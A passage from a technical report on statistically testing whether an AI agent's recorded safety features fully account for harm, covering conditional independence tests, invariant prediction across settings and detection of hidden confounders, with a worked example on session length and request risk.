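### Assumptions that make testing possible

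The theorem doesn't apply to discrete features, provided enough requests share each value. Rounding a rating to six decimals makes it technically discrete, but this doesn't help if hardly any requests share the same rating.

Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that requests with nearly equal S have nearly equal distributions of W and Y. Neykov and colleagues work out the smallest departure from independence that a test can reliably detect under this assumption. When W and Y are discrete and S is a single continuous number, this smallest departure shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the sample size. Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary average.

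Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, use smoothness to extend the shuffling method to continuous features. The analyst can sort the requests by S, pair neighbours, and randomly swap the values of W within each pair. Earlier versions fixed the bins in advance, which could leave some crowded and others nearly empty. Chen and colleagues let the analyst choose bins after seeing S, but not W or Y. They prove that the false-alarm rate exceeds its target by at most

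4 × sum over pairs of (difference in W) × (difference in Y)

where each difference is the total variation distance between the variable's distributions at the pair's two values of S. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and within each pair the chance of a long session differs by at most 0.01 and the chance of harm by at most 0.001. The excess is then at most 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.04, so a 5% test raises false alarms at most 9% of the time.

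Chen and colleagues compare bins of two with an ideal test that uses the true distributions. They find that, with a well-chosen statistic, the signal-to-noise ratio is at least a quarter of the ideal. In a linear model with normal noise and weak dependence, it is about 71% of the ideal for bins of two and would be 89% for bins of five. The possible gain from wider bins is therefore small, and they raise the risk of false alarms because they mix less similar requests. The theorem still applies to this method. Neighbours become more alike as the sample grows, but without further assumptions this can happen arbitrarily slowly.

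The analyst can also avoid the problem if they know the distribution of W given S. Analysts rarely know it for ordinary logs, but a tester who sets session length by tossing a coin knows it exactly, which is one reason to run experiments.

### False alarms from imperfect regressions

The theorem relies on an artificial construction, but popular tests also fail on ordinary data. He et al. trace these failures to errors in the regressions. If both regressions fail to fit the same curve in the data, their residuals become correlated, and the test detects a dependence that the regression errors created. If the relevant conditional averages were known exactly, a valid kernel test could detect any fixed dependence, given enough data.

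In one of their simulations, the kernel test falsely rejected independence 21% of the time when the regressions and the dependence involved the same components of the conditioning variable, and 10% of the time when they involved separate ones. The usual target is 5%. In another simulation, the false rejection rate stayed under control when the regressions had 1,000 training points but rose sharply for some kernel widths when they had only 200. Choosing the width that gave the strongest signal made this worse, because that signal was sometimes regression error.

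More test data may not help, because if the regressions stay fixed, the kernel test will eventually reject independence almost every time, even when it holds. A developer with millions of logged requests and a crude model of harm should therefore expect almost every column to look significant. The developer can check for this by running the same procedure on simulated data in which harm depends only on S and measuring how often the test rejects independence.

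### Testing a whole causal graph

A claim about safety features is often part of a larger causal graph that also shows, for example, how account type affects the danger of requests and the agent's permissions. If the graph is wrong elsewhere, the developer may have misunderstood which variables belong in S. When the log records every variable in the graph, the developer only needs to test whether each one is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. All the other independences the graph implies follow from these. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a graph that implies 35,787 independences, but only 11 need testing.

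This shortcut fails when some parents are hidden, because the analyst can't hold an unrecorded variable fixed. Jeong and colleagues replace a variable's hidden parents with the recorded variables connected to it through hidden common causes, together with the parents of the whole group. Different subsets of the group can give different tests. If three variables in the same example are hidden, the graph implies 753 independences among the rest, but only five need testing.

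In the worst case, the number of tests still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that hidden causes connect. The algorithm therefore lists the tests one at a time, so the analyst can start testing before the list is complete. It does this with polynomial delay, meaning the wait for each new test grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. The algorithm finished within an hour on many benchmark graphs of up to 80 variables, but timed out on some with 70.

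Adding hidden causes to a graph makes it harder to refute. In the earlier example, a user's unrecorded intent affects both the danger rating and harm. That graph does not imply any independence among language, rating and harm, so no independence test on those three columns can refute it.

A graph that does imply independences will usually fail some of the tests. Jeong and colleagues tested an expert graph of protein signalling in human immune cells, using measurements from 853 cells. They found that three of the ten independences failed at the 5% level and suggested that the graph may need revision. But the true false-alarm rate of such tests is unknown, so it is hard to say how many failures are too many.

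Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, compare the graph with scrambled versions of itself. They keep the arrows in place and shuffle the variable names, so each scrambled graph implies the same number of independences, with the same numbers of conditioning variables. The p-value is the share of scrambled graphs that have as few violations as the original or fewer, so a low p-value counts in the graph's favour, unlike in most tests of a model. If the p-value is above 5%, they count the graph as falsified, because it has not done significantly better than random relabelling. They first check that few scrambled graphs imply the same independences as the original, since otherwise the comparison has little power to falsify the graph.

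They applied this test to three real datasets with graphs that experts accept or that follow from the system's design:

| Data | Observations | Variables | Arrows | Independences violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 853 cells | 11 | 19 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 398 models | 6 | 9 | 50% |
| Delays in a cloud application | 432 time periods | 39 | 40 | 22% |

All three violation rates are above the 5% that perfectly calibrated tests would produce if the graphs were right, but the test falsified none of the graphs at the 5% level. The p-value for the protein graph was about 0.03. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts with incomplete knowledge. On all three datasets, the test falsified the experts' graphs when the experts knew the links among at most 80% of the variables.

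The two studies of protein signalling reached different conclusions partly because they used different graphs, with 16 and 19 arrows, and set different standards. A graph can be much better than a random one and still be wrong about several links, as the car data suggest. For a safety claim, the only error that matters may be a missing arrow from session length to harm, which would barely change the overall count of errors. A developer should report the tests that involve harm separately, even if the graph as a whole passes.

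### When the features contain measurement error

A variable can also predict harm at fixed S because the developer measured S inaccurately. Suppose truly dangerous requests lead to harm 10% of the time and safe ones 1% of the time, and nothing else affects the chance of harm. Suppose also that the danger rating mislabels 10% of dangerous requests as safe and 10% of safe requests as dangerous, and that 50% of requests from new accounts are dangerous, compared with 10% of those from established accounts.

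Among requests rated "dangerous", 90% of those from new accounts really are dangerous, compared with 50% of those from established accounts. The harm rates are 9.1% for new accounts and 5.5% for established ones. Account type makes no difference to harm once the true danger is known, but a test with enough data will find that it predicts harm among requests with the same rating, and collecting more data will only make that result more certain.

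The recorded rating does not screen off account type, so the developer is right to reject it as a complete summary. This failure does not show that account type has its own effect on harm, and the remedy is a better rating. To find out whether noise in the rating is the cause, the developer can have a second rater score each request independently. Among requests that both raters call dangerous, the harm rates are about 9.9% for new accounts and 9.1% for established ones, so the gap shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.8. If session length had a real effect of its own, better ratings would not remove it. The raters must make separate mistakes for this check to work, so two copies of the same classifier would not do, because they would repeat each other's errors.

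### When harm affects which cases enter the log

W leaves out the effects of harm, but they can still enter the analysis through the choice of which sessions to keep. If harm and session length both affect which sessions are kept, explaining away can make them look related.

Suppose a company stores every harmful session and every long session, but only a tenth of the harmless short ones, and that risky requests lead to harm 2% of the time regardless of session length. Of every 1,000 short sessions with a risky request, the company keeps the 20 harmful ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so the stored harm rate is about 17%. For long sessions it is still 2%. The storage rule alone makes session length appear to have a large effect on harm.

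The same rule can also reverse a real effect. In the running example, the stored harm rates for risky requests would be 10% in long sessions and 17% in short ones, so long sessions would look safer. If the company knows its storage rule, it can correct the rates by counting each stored harmless short session ten times. It is safer to choose sessions for analysis at random, before anyone knows how they ended.

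### When a test finds no dependence

A test that finds no significant dependence does not show that S screens off W. Software that learns causal graphs from data still deletes a link when a test fails to reject independence. Averin and colleagues point out that when the test has missed a real dependence, the software removes a true link, which can lead to wrong arrows elsewhere. A developer who drops session length from the analysis because p was above 0.05 makes the same mistake.

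To show that an effect is small, the developer needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the developer states a margin, the largest acceptable difference in harm rates. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The developer computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and rejects this assumption and claims equivalence at the 5% level only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

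Suppose 3 of 100 risky requests in long sessions end in harm, and 38 of 1,900 in short sessions do. The difference of one percentage point isn't statistically significant, and its 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9 points. If the developer treats harm rates as equivalent only when they differ by less than one point, it cannot claim equivalence here, because the data are compatible with a harm rate in long sessions almost three times that in short ones. With 2,000 requests of each kind and a 2% harm rate in both, the interval would be about ±0.7 points, and the developer could claim equivalence. A later section covers how to choose the sample size.

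If only an increase in harm matters, the developer can use a one-sided version and check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin. With continuous features, the developer can replace the difference in harm rates with the average product in the GCM, because Shah and Peters prove that, under their conditions, its estimate is approximately normal around the true value. The margin then applies to an average over all values of S, so the interval can be narrow and centred on zero even when long sessions are much more dangerous at high values of S and safer at low ones. The developer should therefore also compute intervals for separate ranges of S.

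## Invariant prediction across settings

A developer can detect some unrecorded causes of harm by comparing settings. A setting is a source of data with its own conditions, such as a test suite, a user group or a deployment. If an unrecorded cause is more common in one setting than in another, the harm rate at the same value of S will usually differ between them.

The argument starts from the standard equation for a variable in a causal graph. Suppose S contains every direct cause of harm, so that

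Y = f(S, U)

where U stands for chance, is independent of S, and has the same distribution in every setting. The probability of harm at S = s in setting e is then

P_e(harm | s) = P(f(s, U) = harm)

The right-hand side does not depend on e. Settings may differ in how often each value of S occurs, but the harm rate at any given value is the same in all of them, so S is an invariant set. Harm is therefore independent of the setting's label given S, and Shah and Peters's theorem applies to tests of invariance when the features are continuous.

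In the running example, risky requests lead to harm 2.4% of the time in testing and 6.0% in use. With 2,000 risky requests from each setting, the developer can expect 48 harmful events in testing and 120 in use. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is about 5.7 times its standard error. If the model and the definition of harm stayed the same, a gap this large refutes closure, even if the developer doesn't know that session length causes it.

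The comparison works only because the two settings have different shares of long sessions. If that share is h, the harm rate for risky requests is

2% + 8% × h

If 5% of sessions are long in each of two test suites, both suites have a rate of 2.4%, so S passes no matter how many requests they contain. If 5% are long in one suite and 10% in the other, the rates are 2.4% and 2.8%, and comparing 2,000 requests from each would detect the difference only about one time in eight.

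### Searching for the causes of an outcome

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this argument into a method for finding causes. The analyst has data on Y and a number of candidate variables from several settings, and doesn't know which candidates are direct causes. The method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, test at level α whether Y depends on the subset in the same way in all settings.
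2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that appear in every subset kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method reports is a direct cause. Let S* be the true set of direct causes. S* is invariant, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. The method reports only the variables common to all the kept subsets, so whenever the test keeps S*, every reported variable belongs to S*. The search may involve thousands of tests, but the guarantee needs no correction for their number because a false discovery can occur only if the test rejects S*.

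The method may find no causes even when the guarantee holds. With only one setting there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. The same happens if Y has the same overall distribution in every setting. Adding settings can only increase the number of causes the method can identify. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between settings, but must not sort cases into settings by Y or by anything Y affects. A developer who put all sessions with user complaints into one setting would break this rule.

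Peters and colleagues tried the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They treated 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one setting and 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene as the other. To check a claim that gene A affects gene B, they looked at the strain without gene A, which they had kept out of the analysis. They counted the claim as correct if gene B's activity in that strain was in the top or bottom 1% of its usual range.

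The method produced eight claims that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time and would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting more than four of the eight right. The other methods they compared got one or two right. However, two of the eight claims were false, even though they had set α so that the chance of any false claim would be 1% if their assumptions held. They list hidden variables, nonlinear effects and problems with the experiments among the possible reasons. When they relaxed their requirement that the model fit the data well, the method produced 21 claims, of which nine were correct.

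### Which sets are invariant

The direct causes are usually not the only invariant set. Peters and colleagues divided the records of 4,739 American pupils by distance from the nearest four-year college and looked for causes of earning a degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, under three conditions (modularity, parent activation and descendant activation), a set is invariant if and only if it contains every direct cause of Y and no direct or indirect effect of Y. The set of direct causes is therefore the smallest invariant set and equals the intersection of all invariant sets.

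A developer's list can pass an invariance test even if it includes features that have nothing to do with harm. This follows partly from the causal Markov condition, because adding a variable that is not an effect of Y to the direct causes of Y does not change Y's conditional probabilities. In simulations with eight candidate variables, three of them direct causes, Patel's test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets that added such a variable to the direct causes.

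The rest of the result follows almost directly from the two activation conditions, which require the settings to expose every set that lacks a direct cause or includes an effect. Patel acknowledges that the theorem doesn't derive this diversity of settings from anything more basic. The theorem's contribution is to separate the conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

**Modularity** means that no setting changes the mechanism that produces Y. The function f and the distribution of U stay the same, though settings may change anything else, including the direct causes. Without modularity, even a complete list of direct causes can fail the invariance test. Suppose the people who label sessions as harmful apply a stricter standard after release. The recorded harm rate then rises at every value of S, even though S includes every direct cause of the harm itself. The developer can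 rule out this explanation by using the same model version and labelling rules in both settings.

Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test for analysts who suspect that the mechanism differs in a few settings. It accepts a set of variables if invariance holds across all but a fixed number of settings. This makes sense in a search for causes, but a developer who used it on a safety claim might discard the settings that refute the claim.

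**Parent activation** means that for every set lacking a direct cause of Y, the probability of Y given that set differs between at least two settings. If session length is a direct cause but two test suites have equal shares of long sessions, this condition can fail, and a set without session length then passes. The condition can also fail when the missing cause differs between settings. If session length matters only for risky requests, two settings that contain only safe requests will have the same harm rate even if their session lengths differ. Patel describes a similar failure in models where Y levels off, so that once one cause is extreme, changes in the others no longer affect Y.

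A set can also pass because it contains a stand-in for the missing cause. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example with two direct causes, one of which depends on a third variable. If no setting changes that dependence, the third variable can replace the cause it influences, and the resulting set is invariant. Similarly, a developer might record account type instead of the agent's permissions. The set passes as long as each account type has the same permissions in every setting, but it stops working when the company changes its permission policy.

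**Descendant activation** means that for every set containing an effect of Y, the probability of Y given that set differs between at least two settings. Without it, a set that includes effects of harm may pass. Few developers would list incident reports as a safety feature, but they might use a danger rating that a classifier computes from the whole transcript after a session ends. If harm leaves traces in the transcript, the rating is partly an effect of harm. Comparing settings can't reveal this problem when the traces and the classifier are the same in all of them. The rating would also be little help in deciding which requests to allow, because it doesn't exist until the session is over.

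*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes which effects of Y an invariant set can still contain when the settings are not diverse enough. The method looks for the invariant set that predicts Y best. Besides the direct causes of Y, this set contains any direct effect of Y that no setting has disturbed, either directly or through another direct effect, along with the other causes of that effect. The paper proves that predictions from this set remain valid in a new setting if it changes only variables that earlier settings changed. If a developer has varied language and topic but never the agent's tools, this guarantee does not cover a release that adds a new tool.

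The number of settings matters less than how they differ. Forty test suites that all use the same prompt templates may be less informative than two that differ in many ways. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that one extra setting is enough to identify all of Y's direct causes if it disturbs every other variable. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that two sufficiently different extra settings can identify the whole causal graph, even when the relationships are nonlinear. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the noise in every variable shifts between settings. They also assume continuous variables, so the result doesn't directly apply when harm is recorded as yes or no.

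### Testing one fixed list

A developer who has already chosen S needs to test only S, once, instead of searching through subsets. This skips the most computationally demanding part of the method, but it also removes the protection that the search provides against weak tests.

In the search, a weak test keeps too many sets. These sets have few variables in common, so the search reports few variables and the analyst learns little. When the developer tests only one list, a weak test can accept it even if it is wrong. In one of Patel's simulations, there were four direct causes among ten variables, and the test examined all 210 possible sets of four. Only one set could be correct, but the test accepted an average of 25 with a sample size of 500, and four with a sample size of 2,000.

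Some tests miss a violation however large the sample is. In the faster of two tests that Peters and colleagues propose, the analyst fits one regression to the data from all settings and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this fails. Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and the candidate feature X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The variances are:

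| | Variance of X₁ | Variance of the copying noise | Slope of Y on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Setting 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The relationship between Y and X₂ is four times as steep in the second setting as in the first. But if both settings supply equal amounts of data, the pooled regression has a slope of 0.5 and its errors have exactly the same distribution in both, so the set containing only X₂ passes. In a search, X₁ alone would also pass, and because the two sets share no features, the search would report none. A developer who tested only X₂ would wrongly conclude that it was sufficient. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate regression in each setting and comparing both the slopes and the average squared errors.

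For a fixed list, only the omitted causes need to shift between settings. The features in S can have the same distribution everywhere, as request risk does in the running example. The developer should choose settings that differ as much as possible in variables outside S, such as session length, language, available tools and user type.

When the developer can measure one of these variables, the comparison also limits how large its effect could be. If nothing else relevant differs between two settings, then

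difference in harm rates = effect of long sessions × difference in their share

Suppose the harm rates for risky requests in two settings agree to within 0.5 percentage points. If long sessions make up 5% of one setting and 50% of the other, they can raise the harm rate by at most about 1.1 points. If the shares are 5% and 10%, the limit is 10 points, more than the true effect of 8 points in the running example. The same agreement is good evidence in the first case but almost worthless in the second. The calculation assumes that no other difference between the settings offsets the effect of session length.

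The developer can't do this calculation for a cause nobody has thought of, because they can't check whether it shifted. Patel likewise notes that data cannot confirm the assumption that shifts don't cancel out. A report of a passed test should therefore state which variables differed between the settings and by how much.

### False alarms in invariance tests

If S takes only a few values, the developer can use the permutation test for recorded variables, with the setting's label in place of session length. Continuous features are harder to handle because the settings usually differ in S as well. If the test doesn't fully account for this, the developer can mistake a difference in the features for a difference in the mechanism of harm.

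Patel measured how often several tests make this mistake, using simulated data from five settings with a sample size of 2,000. Each test had to judge the true set of direct causes, which is invariant, so every rejection was a false alarm. The target rate was 0.05. Patel ran each test 150 times for each of three forms of the relationship between Y and its causes:

| Test | Linear | Nonlinear, unbounded | Nonlinear, levelling off |
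|---|---|---|---|
| Group cases by predicted outcome | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 |
| Flexible regression, group by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 |

The first test fits one regression to all the data, groups cases with similar predictions, and compares the settings within each group. In the linear case, this test would reject even a complete list of causes about half the time. This happens because cases with the same predicted outcome can have very different features. A dangerous request to an agent with few permissions might have the same predicted harm as a mild request to an agent with many. If the first kind of case is more common in one setting and the second in another, any error in the regression looks like a difference between settings.

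The generalised covariance measure rejected the true causes almost every time. One of its two regressions predicts the setting from S. When the settings differ strongly, S nearly determines a case's setting, and the regression error doesn't shrink as the theory requires. Making the regression less constrained reduced the false-alarm rate only to 0.133.

Patel adopted the test in the last row, which uses a more flexible regression, groups cases with similar features, and runs a permutation test on the setting labels within each group. Its false-alarm rates of 0.060 to 0.087 are much closer to the target. With 150 runs, a test with a true rate of 0.05 would often show 0.06 or 0.067, so only the 0.087 is real evidence of excess false alarms.

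The grouping makes the test less likely to detect an effect of Y wrongly included in the set. When Patel added such an effect to the full set of direct causes, the adopted test rejected the set 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same regression without grouping. Both tests always rejected sets that lacked a direct cause, which is the error that matters most for a safety claim. But these simulations used large shifts in the direct causes, and a developer's settings may differ much less. All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Patel also tried to build a benchmark from real data, but its design made the tests lose their calibration.

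### Comparing settings that do not overlap

Invariance applies only to values of S that occur in more than one setting. Suppose every agent in the test suite can only read files, while every agent in use can also delete them. If S includes permissions, no test case has the same S as any case in use, so there are no harm rates to compare. A list of features could therefore pass on these data without being tested. Statisticians use the term "common support" for the requirement that the same values occur in each setting.

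When the feature values in testing and in use partly overlap, the conclusion covers only the shared values. If 30% of requests in use have feature values that never occurred in testing, a passed test applies only to the other 70%. For the 30%, the developer has to assume that the pattern continues, and a regression will produce predictions without any warning that no data support them.

In a search for causes, strong shifts in the candidate variables make invariance more informative, but they also reduce the overlap between settings (common support). Patel points out that no statistic can make up for missing overlap. A developer with a fixed list of features, S, can largely avoid this conflict by matching the settings on S and making them differ in everything else. For example, the developer could come close to an experiment by rerunning risky requests from real use in short sessions and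 comparing the harm rates.

### When a direct cause is hidden

Patel's theorem applies to sets of recorded variables. If an unrecorded cause is part of the chance term U and has the same distribution in every setting, a list can meet all three conditions, pass the test, and still not be causally closed.

Gu and colleagues study what their method finds when one direct cause of Y is hidden. They assume that the hidden variable doesn't affect any of the other direct causes and that it arises the same way in every setting. With enough variation in the recorded variables, the method returns the recorded direct causes of Y and the recorded causes of the hidden variable, which serve as substitutes for it.

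In the running example, suppose that half of coding sessions are long, that no other sessions are, and that the developer records task type but not session length. If coding tasks make up 10% of the tests and all of real use, then long sessions make up 5% of the tests and 50% of real use, as before. Risky requests in coding tasks lead to harm 6% of the time in both settings, because half of coding sessions are long in both. Request risk and task type together therefore pass the comparison, although request risk alone fails it.

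The second list is useful for prediction as long as coding sessions keep their usual length. It is still not closed, because making a coding session longer would raise the chance of harm even if both features stayed the same. If a new interface made every coding session long, the harm rate for risky requests would rise from 6% to 10%.

Such a change would also violate the assumption that the hidden variable arises in the same way everywhere. Gu and colleagues point out that shifting an unrecorded direct cause is equivalent to intervening on Y itself. This is a problem when searching for an invariant set, since there may no longer be one among the recorded variables, but it helps a developer who wants to refute a list, because a shift in an unrecorded cause makes an incomplete list fail. Hidden variables that also affect the safety features need different tests.

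### Invariant risk minimization

All these methods start with named variables. An AI system's raw data consist of text, images or activations, so someone has to decide which features to extract. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which tries to learn the features as well. It looks for a representation of the data for which the same prediction rule is best in every setting.

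Gu and colleagues illustrate the goal with a program that distinguishes cows from camels. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, the program can do well by using the background, but it will fail at a zoo. The best rule based on background changes as the mix of backgrounds changes from one setting to another, while the best rule based on body shape stays the same. A method that requires a stable rule should therefore learn to use body shape.

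In practice the results were disappointing. The full condition is hard to optimize, so the usual implementation adds a penalty that depends on a gradient in each setting. According to later studies that Patel cites, this penalty may not capture the intended invariance, the method performs worse outside the conditions it was designed for, and its improvements over ordinary training often fail to replicate. Gu and colleagues add that the method has no statistical guarantees and that, even for linear models, it needs at least as many settings as variables. Zhang and colleagues describe it as sensitive to its starting point and tuning.

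Patel tested a linear version of invariant risk minimization in a simulation with 1,000 candidate variables, four of which were direct causes. It selected four variables in each run, none of which was a direct cause. At the largest sample size, the linear version of the method by Peters and colleagues found half of the causes on average and selected no false ones. Patel ran the simulation only eight times, on artificial data, so the results are weak evidence about how invariant risk minimization performs with neural networks.

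With the usual squared-error loss, invariant risk minimization compares only the average outcome given the features, so it can miss a change in how widely outcomes vary. This limitation matters less for safety features because when the outcome is a yes-or-no harm, the average is the harm rate, which determines the whole distribution.

Gu and colleagues kept the neural networks but returned to choosing among named variables. One network predicts Y from a selected set of variables, and a second uses only those variables to find patterns in the first one's errors in each setting. Training penalizes the first network for every pattern the second finds. Gu and colleagues prove that this method can recover the invariant relationship from as few as two settings, provided those settings expose every variable that would bias the prediction.

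## Detecting hidden confounders and bounding their effect

In the running example so far, session length affects harm but not how many requests are risky. Now suppose users make risky requests more often in long sessions. Session length, which nobody recorded, then affects both the safety feature S and the harm, so it is a hidden confounder. Using the log to predict what would happen if someone set S therefore gives the wrong answer, even if the population never changes.

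### The running example with a confounder

Suppose half of all requests come from long sessions, with these rates:

| Session | Share of requests that are risky | Harm rate if risky | Harm rate if not risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Short | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

Of every 1,000 requests, 500 come from long sessions, and 200 of those are risky. The other 500 come from short sessions, and 50 of those are risky. Long sessions therefore supply 80% of the 250 risky requests but only 40% of the 750 others. The log shows these harm rates:

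S = 1: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 2% = 8.4%

S = 0: 0.40 × 0.5% + 0.60 × 0.1% = 0.26%

Risky requests appear to be about 32 times as dangerous as the others.

A tester who sets S changes the request but not the session, so half of the requests of each kind then come from long sessions. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, derive the general formula, which weights each value of the hidden variable by its frequency in the whole population:

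P(y | do(s)) = sum over h of P(h) P(y | s, h)

In the example this gives

S = 1: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% = 6.0%

S = 0: 0.50 × 0.5% + 0.50 × 0.1% = 0.3%

The true ratio is 20. The log overstates it because long sessions are overrepresented among risky requests.

Confounding can also make the logged harm rate too low. If 10% of requests in long sessions and 40% in short ones were risky, the logged harm rate for risky requests would be 3.6%, while setting S = 1 would still give 6.0%. A developer who doesn't know what the confounder is can't tell whether the logged rate is too high or too low.

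An experiment that assigned risky requests at random would give 6.0%, while a log from the same population would give 8.4%. This difference, which is absent in the unconfounded example, would reveal the confounder.

### Why a single log cannot show the gap

In a second, hypothetical system, session length has no effect on anything. A quarter of the requests are risky, and harm follows 8.4% of the risky requests and 0.26% of the others. Its log looks the same as the first system's, so no test on these two columns can distinguish the systems, however large the sample. But setting S = 1 leads to harm 8.4% of the time in the second system and 6.0% in the first.

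In *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024) call causal sufficiency empirically untestable because infinitely many models with hidden variables fit any given distribution of the recorded variables. To detect a hidden confounder, the developer therefore needs additional data or an assumption about how the system works.

### Mechanisms that vary together

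Data from several settings can help detect hidden confounders if the parts of the system vary separately. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, each variable responds to its causes through a separate mechanism, and changing one mechanism doesn't alter the others or provide information about them. If this is true and there is no confounder, knowing the share of risky requests in a setting doesn't help predict how often risky requests lead to harm there.

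A hidden confounder links the two. The table shows the running example when settings differ only in their share of long sessions. In the unconfounded version, 25% of requests are risky, whether the session is long or short.

| Long sessions | Risky share, confounded | Harm rate if risky, confounded | Risky share, unconfounded | Harm rate if risky, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 4.5% | 25% | 2.8% |
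| 50% | 25% | 8.4% | 25% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 37% | 9.8% | 25% | 9.2% |

The harm rate per risky request varies between settings with or without confounding, but it rises with the share of risky requests only when there is confounding.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, look for this link in pairs of cases from the same setting. Suppose there are two equally common settings, and 10% of sessions are long in one and 90% in the other. An analyst draws two requests from one setting without knowing which setting it is, and the first request is risky. If the second is risky too, the setting probably has many long sessions, and the first request has a 9.2% chance of ending in harm, compared with 8.0% if the second is not risky. Without confounding, the first request's chance of harm would be the same whether or not the second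 was risky.

When mechanisms vary independently, this dependence between cases provably exists if and only if there is a hidden confounder. The settings must differ in how S arises or in how common the confounder's values are. In effect, the number of settings is the sample size, although drawing many pairs from each setting makes the test more powerful. Five test suites would be far too few, but a developer with hundreds of business customers could treat each customer as a setting.

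### A two-stage test

Testing pairs requires a conditional independence test, which loses power as the number of recorded covariates grows. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) replaces this test with a two-stage procedure.

In the first stage, the analyst fits two regressions in every setting. The first predicts S from the recorded covariates, and the second predicts Y from S and the covariates. The running example has no covariates, so the first regression estimates the share of risky requests and the second estimates the harm rate at each value of S.

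In the second stage, the analyst tests whether the coefficients of the two regressions vary together across settings. The test statistic is

T = sqrt(sum of squared covariances)

where the sum covers every pairing of a coefficient from the first regression with one from the second. To learn how large T can become by chance, the analyst resamples the cases in each setting 1,000 times. Each time, the analyst refits the regressions and shuffles the first regression's coefficients among the settings. The test rejects independence at the 5% level if the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values. Without the resampling, which accounts for errors in the estimated coefficients, the test raised too many false alarms even in large samples.

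The test assumes that the two mechanisms vary independently and that both regressions have the right form. The proof that a confounder makes the coefficients dependent covers linear models with normally distributed noise, and assumes that the confounder acts in every setting.

Karlsson and Krijthe simulated 100 settings with 100 cases each. The table shows how often each test rejected in 250 runs when the baseline level of the outcome also varied between settings:

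| Test | Linear data, no confounder | Linear data, confounder | Cubic data, no confounder | Cubic data, confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, linear regressions | 5% | 100% | 65% | 53% |
| Two-stage, cubic regressions | 6% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Pairs of cases, linear correlation | 4% | 100% | 58% | 43% |
| Outcome compared across settings, linear correlation | 81% | 86% | 68% | 71% |

With suitable regressions, the two-stage test found the confounder every time and raised few false alarms. When it used linear regressions on cubic data, it rejected more often without a confounder than with one, so a rejection was not evidence of confounding.

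Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of American twin births from 1989 to 1991, treating each state as a setting. They took the covariates from the records but generated the treatment and outcome themselves so that they would know the right answer, then hid some of the five confounders. The two-stage test detected the hidden confounders more often than the other methods, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when all five were visible. These results show that the method can work with realistic covariates, but not that real mechanisms vary independently.

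The assumption that mechanisms vary independently is doubtful for AI products. Suppose a company gives its agents fewer permissions in countries where it also monitors them more closely. Permissions and the mechanism of harm then vary together because one team controls both. The test will reject even if no hidden variable confounds permissions and harm within any country. The developer can therefore conclude from a rejection only that there is a confounder, the mechanisms are dependent, or a regression is wrong. Karlsson and Krijthe argue that dependent mechanisms can only add false alarms, so a pass is easier to interpret, provided the test had enough settings to detect a confounder.

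Passing the two-stage test does not establish causal closure, though. In the unconfounded version of the running example, the test should pass even though session length still changes the harm rate at fixed S. The last row of the table counts rejections caused by such changes as false alarms because it concerns confounding, but many of those rejections would be correct in a test of closure. If the harm rate at fixed S differs between settings but the two-stage test passes, a hidden direct cause that doesn't affect S is a likely explanation.

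After detecting a confounder, the developer still needs to know how much it matters. Reddy and Balasubramanian propose several measures of confounding on a scale from 0 to 1. One compares the observed and interventional distributions in both directions, S to Y and Y to S, and uses the smaller of the two average divergences. In the running example this measure is about 0.001, even though the harm rate of risky requests estimated from the log is off by 2.4 percentage points. Like the average leakage discussed earlier, the measure is a poor guide to the size of a rare harm.

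### Detection within one setting

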